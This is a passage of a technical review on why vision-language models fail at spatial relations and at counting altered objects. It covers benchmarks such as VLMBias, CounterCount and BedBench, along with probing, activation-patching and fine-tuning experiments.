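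These models rely on two-dimensional positions in the encoder to judge left and right, and while those positions are intact, the flattened order of the patches hardly matters. CLIP's encoder already gives each patch a learned position. If LLaVA works the same way, adding 2D positions after the encoder would help little, though nobody has run this test on Alam and colleagues' versions.

### Discarded by the encoder or out of reach

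Image search also uses CLIP-style models without a language model. A search for "a dog to the left of a sofa" compares the vector for that phrase with one stored vector per image, and returns images with the dog on either side of the sofa. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou asked whether the stored vector has lost the arrangement or whether the comparison fails to use it. The encoder could lose the arrangement during pooling, when it condenses its grid of patch vectors into one vector for the whole image.

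Their first test used What's Up photographs and their mirror images. If z(I) is the vector for image I and F flips the image horizontally, then

z⁻(I) = ½ (z(I) − z(FI))

keeps only the part of the vector that changes sign in the mirror. A probe trained on z⁻ told which object was on the left with 77% to 99% accuracy across ten encoders. The ordinary comparison with a caption scored between 47% and 51%. On these clean photographs, the information had survived pooling but the captions could not reach it.

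To test whether bad captions explained the poor results, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for a pair that would separate left from right on photographs not used in the search. Nine encoders stayed near chance. On the tenth, ConvNeXt-CLIP, the best pairs typically scored 68%. The difference between "left" and "right" in the text vectors was almost perpendicular to the corresponding difference in the image vectors, so comparing text and image vectors gives almost no information about the relation.

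A second test led to a different diagnosis. The researchers pasted two cut-out objects onto a plain background and moved them around each other in steps of 90 degrees, making 300 sets of four pictures. The left and right versions differ only in which object is in which position. Probes of the pooled vector could distinguish objects side by side from objects one above the other at least 99.8% of the time, but for nine of the ten encoders, neither simple nor more flexible probes could determine which object was on which side. The patch vectors still contained this information, and reading them directly identified the correct arrangement out of four in 81% to 99% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

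Results on cluttered photographs look more like those of the second test. On VSR's left-right items, a probe on the pooled vector scored only 47.5% to 52.7%. Pooling therefore seems to discard left-right information in ordinary scenes, as it does in the artificial sets, whereas in clean pictures of two objects the information is unreachable.

Both problems arise after the patch grid, so one repair covers both. For each image, the system stores an additional vector

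X = (1/N) Σ xⱼ pⱼ,

where N is the number of patches, pⱼ the vector of patch j and xⱼ its horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right (before scaling the result to unit length). For the query "A left of B", it takes the text vector for B minus the one for A and multiplies the result with X. The score is high when patches resembling B lie further right than patches resembling A. Nothing has to be trained.

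Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tried this on 118,287 photographs, comparing each correct picture with others that contained the same two kinds of object in the opposite arrangement. The correct picture ranked higher in 51% to 53% of these comparisons with the ordinary score and in 81% to 96% with the repair. A batched query took less than a millisecond.

They also tried the desk program's method, using an open-vocabulary detector and comparing box centres. It was about as accurate as the repair. Both scored 99.0% on What's Up, and on VSR the detector scored 77.5% and the repair 76.3%. The detector gives no answer when it cannot find an object, and it must run again for each new query unless the system stores its boxes. The repair's advantage is its speed in a large image search.

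Both methods need A, B and the relation as inputs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou had a language model rephrase the queries freely, then used a simple parser to recover these three parts. The parser succeeded on only 37% of the left-right queries, so most of them never reached the arithmetic. The repair's average accuracy fell from 87% to 63%, although the arithmetic itself was unchanged.

*Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar diagnosis by analysing the score mathematically. "Dog left of sofa" and "sofa left of dog" contain the same words, so any score that ignores word order must rate them equally, however good the encoder is. CLIP's caption vector responds to word order, but CLIP still scored 49.6% on a balanced set of left-right captions. The paper's fix is to estimate the centre of the image patches that match each word and subtract one centre from the other. On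 the text side, *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (Garg and Shani, 2026) finds that a relation can be identified from the model's representations of its own words, but is lost when the model condenses the sentence into one vector.

In generative VLMs such as LLaVA and Qwen, the language model receives a grid of visual tokens, so pooling cannot remove the spatial relation before it gets there. On the same balanced set, Li and colleagues measured 65.8% for LLaVA-1.5 and 74.8% for the much newer Qwen3.6, scored by the probability each model assigned to the answers. With an unrelated picture, both fell to about 49%, so the models had been using the image. A high score alone does not show this, since on another test, about who does what to whom, LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.3% with the right picture and still 88.5% with an unrelated one.

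### Merged tokens and hidden objects

Judging "in front" is harder than judging "left" because an image records no depth. The desk table in the first section also lacks depth, so although the boxes of the second mug and the laptop overlap, no column shows which is nearer. In *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?*, Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma (2026) tested six models on 3,034 questions about generated indoor scenes. For some questions, the models had to identify what would become visible if an object were removed or transparent, or which objects to remove to reveal another.

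The models scored between 6% and 45% on these occlusion questions. Gemini 3.1 did best, with about 44% on each kind, while GPT-5.2 scored about 24%. The same models planned swaps of visible objects correctly 53% to 97% of the time. Strict scoring may explain some of the gap, since an answer to the removal and transparency questions had to name every hidden object and no others.

To look for the cause, the researchers opened up Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smallest of the six. They took 163 occlusion questions that it had answered wrongly, replaced the vectors of the relevant patches with noise, and then restored the original vectors at one point in the network at a time. If p is the probability of the model's original answer, the recovery at that point is

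S = (p restored − p corrupted) / (p original − p corrupted).

A recovery of 1 means restoring this point undoes all the damage. Recovery was close to 1 throughout the vision encoder. It dropped to between 0.15 and 0.30 at the mergers, which combine neighbouring vectors into visual tokens, and returned to 1 at the first layer of the language model. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that spatial information becomes inaccessible when the model merges its tokens.

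The results could also be explained without any loss of information in the mergers. In an undisturbed run, all the image information that reaches the first language-model layer has passed through a merger. If restoring that layer fully recovers the answer, the mergers must have passed on what the answer depends on. Qwen3-VL also has four mergers, one main and three that carry vectors from earlier encoder blocks. Restoring one leaves the other three corrupted, which could by itself cause the dip. All 163 cases are failures, so the experiment tracks the model's own wrong answer. It shows which parts of the network carry that answer, and only indirectly where the correct one was lost.

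Maheshwari and colleagues stress that the result comes from one model. They suggest keeping some tokens unmerged or training the merger to predict depth, but they have tested neither.

The result also shouldn't be extended to left and right, because Qwen3-VL-4B merges its tokens too and answered 93.2% of the CV-Bench questions correctly. Merging four neighbouring tokens makes the grid coarser but keeps its rows and columns, whereas CLIP's pooling leaves one vector for the whole picture. Depth order may depend on finer detail, such as which outline interrupts which. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's tests can't settle whether it does, because they rely on mirroring and rotating a picture, and neither operation swaps front and back.

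### Mixing up the two objects

A generative VLM may also confuse left and right after it has located both objects. "Is the mug left of the laptop?" and "Is the laptop left of the mug?" concern the same two positions but need opposite answers. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) asked ten models such questions in pairs and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. On the What's Up benchmark, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.9% of single questions correctly, but 81.0% of the pairs in which the two objects were swapped in the question.

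Song and colleagues then traced the relation through three VLMs by copying internal vectors between runs, much as Che and colleagues did for counts. When the two objects had swapped places in the picture, copying the vectors of the visual tokens in the early layers almost completely changed the answer. In the middle layers the effect moved to the objects' names in the question, so location had passed from the image to the words, and in the late layers it moved to the last token before the answer. When only the objects' roles in the question had changed, copying the vectors of their names had an effect from the first layers.

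The researchers also found a direction in the internal vectors that represents which object the question is about. They estimated this direction from artificial scenes, but pushing the vectors along it improved accuracy and consistency on photographs in most settings.

Extra answer options can also cause errors after the model has located the objects. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) studied questions that seven models got wrong once a third spatial option was added. The models almost always chose the new option, yet a probe recovered the true relation from their internal vectors with 99.8% accuracy. Their encoders therefore probably registered the arrangement, although, as with counts, the probe's accuracy doesn't prove that the models use this information.

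Cui and colleagues found that in most of their models' remaining left-right errors, the model gives the same answer when the two objects in the question are swapped. For example, it may say that the mug is to the left of the laptop and also that the laptop is to the left of the mug. Asking both questions exposes this kind of error even when the right answer is unknown, but it requires a second call to the model.

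## Counting stripes on altered logos and legs on altered animals

A model that knows chickens have two legs can answer a question about a chicken's legs without counting them. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of familiar things so that the well-known number was wrong, then tested whether models counted. Their benchmark, VLMBias, includes a chicken with three legs, an Adidas-like logo with four stripes and a US flag with 14 stripes. They first released it in 2025 and tested five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

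### Making the pictures

For the animals, o4-mini listed 100 well-known species. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an image generator, drew a side view of each and then added one leg. The researchers inspected the results by hand and kept one clear picture for each of 91 animals (23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals).

In an early trial, o4-mini correctly counted the four stripes of the altered Adidas logo on a plain white background. Vo and colleagues then made the task harder by putting logos where people normally see them, on athletes' shoes and the fronts of cars. o4-mini made the altered flags by editing the code that draws the real ones, and the researchers checked every result. Scripts drew the boards and grids.

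The patterned grids are new, so a model can't have memorised them. Each cell contains dots or tally marks, with more in the cells nearer the centre, and one cell breaks the pattern. The model's expectation here comes from the neighbouring cells.

The questions are worded neutrally. For example, "How many legs does this animal have?" mentions neither the species nor its usual number of legs. As a check, Vo and colleagues asked about 66 unaltered pictures, and all five models recognised every subject and gave the correct number every time.

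The table shows average percentages across the five models. The last column is the share of answers that would have been right for the ordinary version or, in the grids, would have fitted the pattern.

| Domain | Alteration | Images | Correct | Usual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 273 | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Logos | Extra stripes, curves, rings, points or prongs | 207 | 6.1 | 93.0 |
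| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess pieces (Western and Chinese) | One piece missing or replaced | 144 | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Optical illusions | Answer reversed in half the images | 396 | 50.9 | – |
| Patterned grids | One mark changed in one cell | 168 | 22.4 | 43.5 |

The models' average accuracy across the seven domains is 17.05%, the paper's headline figure for counting. The optical illusions raise this average because their questions are yes-or-no, so guessing scores 50%. In the six domains where the models had to count, the average is 11.4%, and 80% of the answers gave the usual number. Humanity's First Exam describes a related error, in which a model answers a familiar question instead of the one asked.

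When Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 each question five times, the models usually repeated the same answer. The most frequent answer made up 93% of the answers on average, and at least one of the five answers was correct for only 27% of the questions. Even with the ordinary and altered animals side by side, the five models detected the difference in the number of legs in only 12% of the pairs.

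### Expectation or poor eyesight

Vo and colleagues then removed the backgrounds by isolating the objects in the photographs with a segmenter, cropping the animals to their legs, and redrawing the flags, boards and grids without their familiar surroundings. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. The stripes and legs were still there, but much of what identifies a brand or an animal was gone. If the models had simply been unable to see the details, removing the surroundings should have made little difference.

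Cropping, though, also makes the remaining part larger and removes clutter, which would also help a model whose errors came from poor visual perception. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a later test with its own altered pictures, avoided this by keeping the counted parts sharp and at the same size while blurring everything else. Accuracy rose by only 4.3 points on average over 16 models. This probably understates the effect of recognition, because a leg or a feather may still reveal that the subject is a bird. Still, the small gain suggests that some of the 21 points came from better visibility.

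The rival explanation, that the altered details are hard to see, has some support in VLMBias itself. The models scored 0.4% on car logos, which are tiny, and 17.6% on shoe logos, which are larger. They also did worse on stripes, which touch, than on separate stars. The high share of usual answers doesn't rule this explanation out. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an animal has n legs, given a picture, is

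P(n | picture) ∝ P(picture | n) × P(n),

where P(n) is how common n legs are in such animals. If the picture is unclear, the first factor is about the same for four and five, and the second decides in favour of four. A careful observer with poor eyesight would therefore also give the usual number.

Several other results count against eyesight as the whole explanation:

- Making the pictures three times as wide, 1,152 pixels instead of 384, raised average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%.
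- People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time. With 0.2 seconds they managed 50%, and 34% of their answers gave the usual number. This study had 78 participants and covered only the animals, so it can't show that the car logos are legible.
- Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered average accuracy by 4.5 points, although the object itself was unchanged. Similarly, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that accuracy on altered animals fell from 33.0% to 28.9% when the question first stated the usual number of legs.

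Naming the subject in the question doesn't always make a difference. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words such as "parrot" with "animal" in their questions and found almost no change, which suggests that recognising the subject in the picture is enough to trigger the expectation.

Vo and colleagues also examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, using new pictures of mammals with four or five legs. A probe on the vision encoder's output told the two apart with 95% accuracy. The full model scored 50%, no better than chance, because it answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The encoder's output therefore contained information about the difference that the model's answers did not reflect. But if the five-legged pictures went through an extra round of editing, as in the main benchmark, the probe may partly have detected traces of that editing. The model also counted poorly when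 prior knowledge could not bias its answer, scoring only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five.

Giving the models a hint separates the two problems more clearly. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini one normal and one altered animal, both correctly labelled, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, because nearly four in five answers were now some other wrong number. The same hint raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 9.5% to 60.8%. So expectation explains most of GPT-4.1's errors on the animals, whereas o4-mini could not count the legs even after it had stopped giving the usual number.

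The background result is also mixed. The share of usual answers fell by 40.6 points, with correct answers replacing about half of the lost share and different mistakes replacing the other half.

### Longer reasoning

Vo and colleagues counted the reasoning tokens of three models: o3, o4-mini and xAI's Grok-4. Accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to a peak of about 40% and then fell. The share of answers that gave the usual number kept falling, so after the longest reasoning the models tended to give a different wrong number instead. o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36% of the questions.

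The data don't show that longer reasoning caused the decline, which the researchers call "overthinking". Each model set its own reasoning length, which may have been longest for the pictures that were hardest for it. The category for the longest reasoning also contained only 57 answers from Grok-4, 13 from o4-mini and one from o3. The data don't show that reasoning length caused the peak either, because the reasoning models did far better on chess pieces than on animals, so accuracy at a given length depends on which domains the answers came from.

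Alzahrani and colleagues tested this more directly by switching reasoning on and off in four open models. Reasoning raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points on average. They also told all 16 models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw, which raised accuracy by a similar 4.3 points overall.

### What has changed since 2025

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 30.7% on VLMBias, and Grok-4 scored 17.7%. GPT-5 scored 84.7% on chess pieces, which accounted for more than half of its lead over o4-mini, but 4.8% on the altered animals.

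Nobody appears to have published a test of 2026 models on the original images. Batra (2025), in *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, gave the model four home-made drawings, including a cat with six legs and a flag with seven stripes, and it counted correctly in all of them. But the drawings were simple shapes, and the cat picture had the words "Count carefully!" written on it, so the result is weak evidence about realistic images.

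*CounterCount* is the closest test of newer models. It has 554 pairs of pictures, each with one ordinary picture and one showing a different number of some part, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. An image generator changed only the counted part, and the researchers checked each pair by hand. The 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose among four possible numbers with reasoning switched off.

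The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, and 77% of their errors on altered pictures were the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, behind the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). A high score on ordinary pictures is therefore poor evidence that a model counts. People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, but that score is based on the majority vote of 25 screened participants per picture, so individuals would probably score somewhat lower.

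The rise in accuracy from 17% in VLMBias to 49.5% in *CounterCount* does not measure progress, because the pictures differ. Vo and colleagues mostly changed a number by one in VLMBias, while many of the alterations in *CounterCount* are larger and easier to notice. Alzahrani and colleagues also kept most numbers in *CounterCount* small. They criticise VLMBias for including high counts, such as the 19 lines each way on a Go board, which a model may get wrong even if it has no expectation about the answer. The four answer options in *CounterCount* matter less to the comparison, since accuracy without them was still 46.8%.

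The models had more trouble counting when parts were missing than when parts were added. They gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when the alteration removed something, such as one of four legs, and 22% to 36% of the time when it added something.

The effect of model size may have changed. In VLMBias, the larger versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, gave the usual number more often than the smaller ones. In *CounterCount*, larger models did better within every open family except Gemma 3. The test did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026. The models it did include may have scored below their best because reasoning was switched off.

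Other benchmarks include similar conflicts. *HoloCount* (2026) has realistic pictures, such as one of a lobster with one claw. *DecoyCount* (2026) records in advance the wrong number each picture is likely to prompt, so researchers can tell an expected mistake from a random one.

### Would computation help?

Code counts a detector's boxes without bias toward the usual total, but the detector itself can be biased. If it was trained only on ordinary chickens, it may return two leg boxes for a chicken with three legs.

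Vo and colleagues came close to testing this with Moondream-2B, a small open model whose counting function returns a list of coordinates. Their code took the length of the list as the answer. They also tested Molmo-72B, which pointed at the objects only about half the time, and o4-mini with Python tools for cropping and enlarging images. The table compares the accuracy of these three models, in per cent, with the average of the original five. The o4-mini column covers only the largest images.

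| Domain | Five models | o4-mini with Python | Moondream-2B | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1 | 3.3 | 74.4 | 48.9 |
| Logos | 6.1 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 9.2 |
| Flags | 9.3 | 21.6 | 55.0 | 36.3 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 | 51.0 | 35.1 | 36.8 |
| Game boards | 2.3 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 53.6 |
| Patterned grids | 22.4 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 14.0 |

On the altered animals, listing coordinates and counting them worked far better than answering directly, even for Moondream-2B, a tiny model. Molmo-72B counted the legs correctly 90.1% of the time when it pointed to them. These results weaken the claim that the extra legs are too hard to see.

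The method did much worse in other domains. Moondream-2B got almost every game board wrong, perhaps because a row is harder to mark with a point than a leg is. In the grids, it had to count the marks in one named cell and never succeeded. On the small car logos and larger shoe logos together, it did little better than o4-mini with Python. Counting the listed points is exact, so the errors come from which points the model listed.

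Access to Python raised o4-mini's average accuracy on the same images only from 23.2% to 25.1%. The model used its tools on 30% of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions averaged 52%, but it was only 8% on the animals, where 79% of its answers gave the usual number of legs.

Vo and colleagues also told the original five models to locate each leg and count them one by one, but accuracy on the animals rose only from 2.1% to 2.8%. With Moondream-2B, the researchers' code computed the total from the list of coordinates, so the two had to match.

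Neither Vo and colleagues nor Alzahrani and colleagues ran an ordinary open-vocabulary detector on the altered pictures and counted its boxes, so it is still unknown how often such a detector would miss a chicken's third leg.

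## Counting the blocks of each colour in a 3D object

Most of the 13 tasks in BedBench, a benchmark published in October 2026, use randomly generated objects, so a model cannot answer them from memory as it can a question about a chicken's legs. One task shows an object from two opposite sides and asks how many blocks of each colour it contains. No other task in the benchmark has a wider gap between people and models.

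A program builds each object from 10 to 15 connected cubes in 4 to 12 colours and records the correct counts. It places colours of similar brightness, such as red and magenta, on neighbouring blocks, and rejects objects in which a block is practically invisible from both sides. A later check found one such object among the 100 in the test, and leaving it out changed no model's accuracy by more than a point.

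An object might have three red blocks, two blue, two teal and one each of four other colours. The score compares 12 numbers, one for each colour in the palette, and an answer is correct only if all 12 match. If a model gets each number right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability

p¹².

A model that counts each colour correctly 90% of the time would therefore score 28%, and a score of 93% requires about 99.4% accuracy per colour.

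### How people and models scored

The researchers tested 12 open models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, GLM and Kimi families, plus GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models already existed. GPT-5 was more than a year old, and the test included no Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on six of the tasks. The last column is the score for always giving the most frequent correct answer.

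| Task | People | Best of 16 models | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of blocks of each colour | 93.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Most common colours | 76.7 | 37.0 | 9.0 |
| Total number of blocks | 76.7 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| Number of different colours | 83.3 | 70.0 | 24.0 |
| Does the object fit into a given container? | 73.3 | 91.6 | 50.0 |
| Is any column taller than a given height? | 63.3 | 90.0 | 77.0 |

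Gemma 4 31B, an open model, averaged 7.2% over five runs with reasoning on. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6%, Gemini 3 Flash 4%, GPT-5 3% and Grok 4.20 1%, each in a single run at high reasoning effort. The test has 100 objects, so these differences amount to a few answers.

The human results come from only 30 unpaid volunteers aged 16 to 35, whom the researchers recruited through their own networks. Each volunteer answered one question per task. Twenty-eight counted the colours correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 79% to 98%. Even the lower end is more than ten times the best model's score. Smaller differences in the table are less certain. For example, people did worse at naming the most common colours than at counting every colour, even though correct counts are enough to identify the most common ones. With 30 answers per task, this difference may be due to chance.

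Strict scoring only partly explains the models' low scores. With reasoning off, the 12 open models counted 32.5% of the colours present in an object correctly. They reported too few blocks for 14.8% of colours and too many for 52.7%, perhaps because they counted blocks visible in both pictures twice, though the researchers did not test this. Accepting every count within one block of the truth would raise the average score from 0.7% to only 20.9%.

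### Simpler questions and flatter pictures

A model might fail because it has to keep track of many colours at once. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) tested models on pictures with one to three types of object and found that they had particular trouble counting when there were several types. So the BedBench researchers asked the 12 open models about one colour at a time and combined the 12 answers.

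Asking about each colour separately barely changed accuracy on the colours present, which went from 32.5% to 33.2%. Five models improved and seven got worse, with changes ranging from a gain of 26 points to a loss of 33. The separate questions also led models to report absent colours more often. Models correctly answered zero for absent colours 78% of the time in the joint list, but only 50% of the time when asked about each colour alone. None of the 12 models got a single complete set of counts right.

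The next test removed the third dimension. The researchers drew each object's blocks as square tiles on a flat picture, with no tile touching another. The colours and correct counts stayed the same. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, rose from 3.0% to 52.4% exact match.

Of the 238 wrong answers on the tiles over five runs, 187 were wrong only because the model called one gold block yellow. If gold and yellow count as the same colour, the score is 89.8% on the tiles but still only 6.0% on the 3D objects. The model's counts added up to an average of 11.5 blocks for the tiles and 14.9 for the 3D objects, compared with a true average of 11.4.

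Qwen3.5-27B can therefore count small numbers of coloured squares and report them in the required format. Its difficulty comes from the 3D presentation, but the test does not show which part, because the tiles remove the object's shape, the overlap between blocks and the need to match two views at the same time.

More reasoning raised the average score of the 12 open models on the 3D version only from 0.7% to 1.0%. The researchers read a sample of reasoning texts from all the tasks and found a misreading of the image in 42 of the 44 that ended in a wrong answer. The models usually built on the misreading instead of correcting it. Larger models did better on several BedBench tasks, but their scores on the 3D version stayed close to zero.

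### What training and probes recover

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on 800 newly generated objects raised exact match on the 100 test objects from 3.0% to 68.6%. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing weights. It changed only the language model and left the vision encoder and the connector as they were, so the visual tokens already contained enough information to count the blocks in most objects.

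Results from a probe supported the same conclusion. The researchers trained the probe on the same 800 objects to read the 12 counts from the visual tokens that enter Qwen3.5-27B's language model. It learned which tokens to weight and how to turn them into counts, and got all 12 right for 65.0% of the test objects. The score was 61.7% on the vision encoder's output, before the connector. For Gemma 4 31B, the probe scored 44.7% on the encoder's output, while the model itself scored 4.0% with reasoning off.

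Such a result shows that some function of the chosen type can turn the model's vectors into the right answer, even for new objects. It does not show that the model computes that function. The probe's designers trained it on this specific task and corrected it 800 times. The language model has to produce words from the same vectors, and its training may never have rewarded computing this function. In a broad sense the pixels contain the counts too, since people can work them out from the pictures. A probe measures how easily a given type of function can extract the counts.

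A probe can also fail to recover information that is present. Simpler probes recovered at most 3.5% of the complete counts because they averaged all the patch vectors and were trained on only 100 objects.

Comparing the probe's 65.0% with the original model's 3.0% is somewhat unfair, because only the probe was trained on this task. The fine-tuned model was trained on the same 800 objects and scored 68.6%, slightly more than the probe. The language model can use the information after training, so the 3.0% reflects a missing skill more than a fixed limit of the network.

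### Correct counts that the model does not use

The number of blocks of each colour determines which colours are most common. In the example object, red is the most common, with three blocks. The researchers asked the fine-tuned model in several ways which colours were most common, with reasoning switched off. They gave it either the images or a text list of counts without images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

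| Source of the answer | All objects | Only when the model's own counts were exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from the images | 35.0 | 40.8 |
| The model, from its own counts as text | 74.2 | 99.4 |
| Code that picks the highest of the model's counts | 74.6 | – |
| The model, from the true counts as text | 99.0 | – |

The right-hand column gives the central comparison. The model counted every colour correctly from the images in 343 of 500 runs. For objects it had counted correctly, it named the most common colours 99.4% of the time when given those counts as text, but only 40.8% of the time when given just the images. Fine-tuning had taught the model to list the counts from images, but not to use those quantities to answer a different question.

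Using code for the last step brings almost no advantage. The model's answer matched the highest number in the list 99.6% of the time, so taking the maximum in code raised accuracy only from 74.2% to 74.6%. The benefit came from having the counts written down, whether the model or code then compared them. Almost all the remaining errors came from wrong counts, which taking the maximum in code can't correct.

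This inconsistency also existed before fine-tuning. With reasoning off, the 12 open models' answers about the most common colours matched their own counts for only 21.6% of objects, compared with 2.4% expected by chance. The four commercial models' answers matched their own counts 39.0% of the time.

Computing the total number of blocks from the models' own colour counts would have been much less accurate than using their direct answers. The sum of an open model's colour counts equalled the true total only 3.8% of the time, while its direct answer was right 31.8% of the time. The models mostly overcount, so adding up a dozen counts also adds up their errors.

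### From BlindTest to three stages of counting

The idea that models have visual information they fail to report comes from an earlier, simpler test. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven tasks such as deciding whether two circles overlap, counting how often two lines cross, or counting the circles in a logo like the Olympic rings. Four leading models of the time averaged 58% accuracy, according to the team's workshop paper, *Vision language models fail to translate detailed visual features into words*.

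The 2024 paper's title suggests that the models cannot see, and Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues at first blamed the way models turn images into tokens. The workshop paper's title gives a different diagnosis, that the encoder captures the details but the model fails to put them into words. The 2025 revision of the original paper uses this diagnosis as its subtitle. BedBench's probe results extend the diagnosis from flat shapes to 3D objects.

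Pang and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, looked for the point of failure by dividing counting into three stages. Individuation means telling the objects apart, magnitude awareness means registering how many there are, and symbolic mapping means turning that quantity into a number word. For each picture of a Go board they compared the true count G, the model's answer P and a hidden number H, the total from their probe for black stones. The two differences

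|H − G| and |H − P|

separate errors in vision from errors in the language model.

In their tiny model, only the second difference grew when a picture had more stones than any training picture. The features behind H also affected the answer. When the number of stones was within the training range, masking one to five tokens that the probe had marked as stones lowered the model's count by exactly the number masked.

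Pang and colleagues tested magnitude awareness by having the model judge whether a picture and a string of text contained the same number of items, which it could answer with yes or no instead of a number word. The model judged more than 70% of the pairs correctly with 50 to 99 stones, a range in which it never named the right number. Guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew and reached chance above 100, where the text was also longer than any in training.

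The model's wrong counts clustered at 49, the largest number it had learned for pictures, and at small numbers such as 5 and 6, rather than near the true count. Sometimes it gave no answer. Pang and colleagues then looked for the attention heads (the parts of a network that pass information between tokens) that counting depends on. In 74% of cases, the heads needed for counting stones did not overlap with those needed for counting characters in text. The researchers conclude that the model has separate representations of number for pictures and for text, with no link between them for quantities it has not encountered in both. They call this the fractured magnitude hypothesis.

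On boards with up to 20 stones, Qwen3-VL-32B's answers became unreliable above five stones and were almost never right at 15. Probes still recovered the number of stones with over 99% accuracy in the first 40 layers of the language model, and the count encoded in its hidden states was off by less than 0.1 stones on average.

These results support the first stage more strongly than the second. The researchers' code does the adding, so the hidden number proves that the model represents the individual stones, but not that it ever forms the total. The yes-or-no comparison is better evidence for a total, but it was well short of perfect.

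A lack of number words cannot explain the errors on BedBench either. Each colour present in a BedBench object has 1.5 blocks on average, and every model can output "one" and "two". Qwen3.5-27B also reported the same quantities well when the blocks were flat tiles. The step at which counting fails can depend on the task. On the Go boards, the objects are easy to separate but the numbers are large, whereas in BedBench the numbers are small and the hard part is working out from two views which blocks there are.

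### Asking again when the model is probably wrong

El-Shangiti and colleagues asked why the true count that they found inside small models does not reach the answer. The true count became readable in earlier layers than the model's own answer. To compare what the probes for the two had learned, they measured how far the directions that each one uses overlap. With U and V as sets of perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the overlap is

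(1/k) Σ σᵢ(UᵀV),

where σ₁ to σₖ are the singular values of the product. The overlap is 1 if both probes use the same directions and 0 if the directions are perpendicular.

The overlap was close to zero for flexible probes and higher but still limited for linear ones. El-Shangiti and colleagues take this to mean that the model stores the right count along one set of directions and produces its answer from another. Low overlap does not prove this, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, two probes can use different directions even when they read the same thing. Pushing the vectors along the probe's direction gives stronger evidence, since it raised accuracy from about 27% to 46% on the best of four sets of synthetic images. They tried this on only one model, InternVL2-1B.

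That intervention needs the correct answer in advance, so El-Shangiti and colleagues also built a method that works without it. A probe uses the model's internal vectors to estimate whether the count is wrong. If an error seems likely, the program sends the model a prompt stating that its answer is "definitely wrong" and requesting the correct count. On synthetic images with up to nine objects, this raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average and by up to 15.6.

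Much of the gain came from asking the model again. InternVL2-4B, the model with the 15.6-point gain, improved by 16.2 points when the program challenged every answer. Challenging every answer added an average of 3.4 points across the four models and four synthetic sets. The probe saves calls and protects answers that are already right. Without it, InternVL2-1B's accuracy fell on two of the four sets.

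A prompt can also help by making clear what to count. *DecoyCount* contains 1,586 real photographs with features designed to mislead a model about which things to count. Models did better when a cue indicated the intended counting method, so part of their error on the neutral question came from choosing the wrong method. Placing the question in a realistic scenario without such a cue did not improve overall accuracy.

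### Retraining the last layer

The final step in a language model is the output layer, which multiplies the last vector h by a matrix W to give a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W h.

A linear probe on h has the same form as the model's output layer, so it is no more powerful. *RepProbe* applies this argument to counting repeated actions in videos. If a linear probe can read the count from the last vector, the count is already in a form the output layer can use. The models still tended to give a number more often if it is common in text (a correlation of 0.41).

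Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, reached the same conclusion about still images and tried to fix the problem. They tested models on pictures of one to nine coloured shapes on a black grid. The best model, PaliGemma 2, was right 74.9% of the time. A linear probe on the last vector was almost perfect, while LLaVA-OneVision's output layer was about 30 points less accurate using the same vector.

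They then retrained only the output layer of five models, using shapes and colour combinations that were not in the test. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, to 78%. InternVL3 gained the most, 21 points, from 52% to 74%. Training ran on a single older graphics card.

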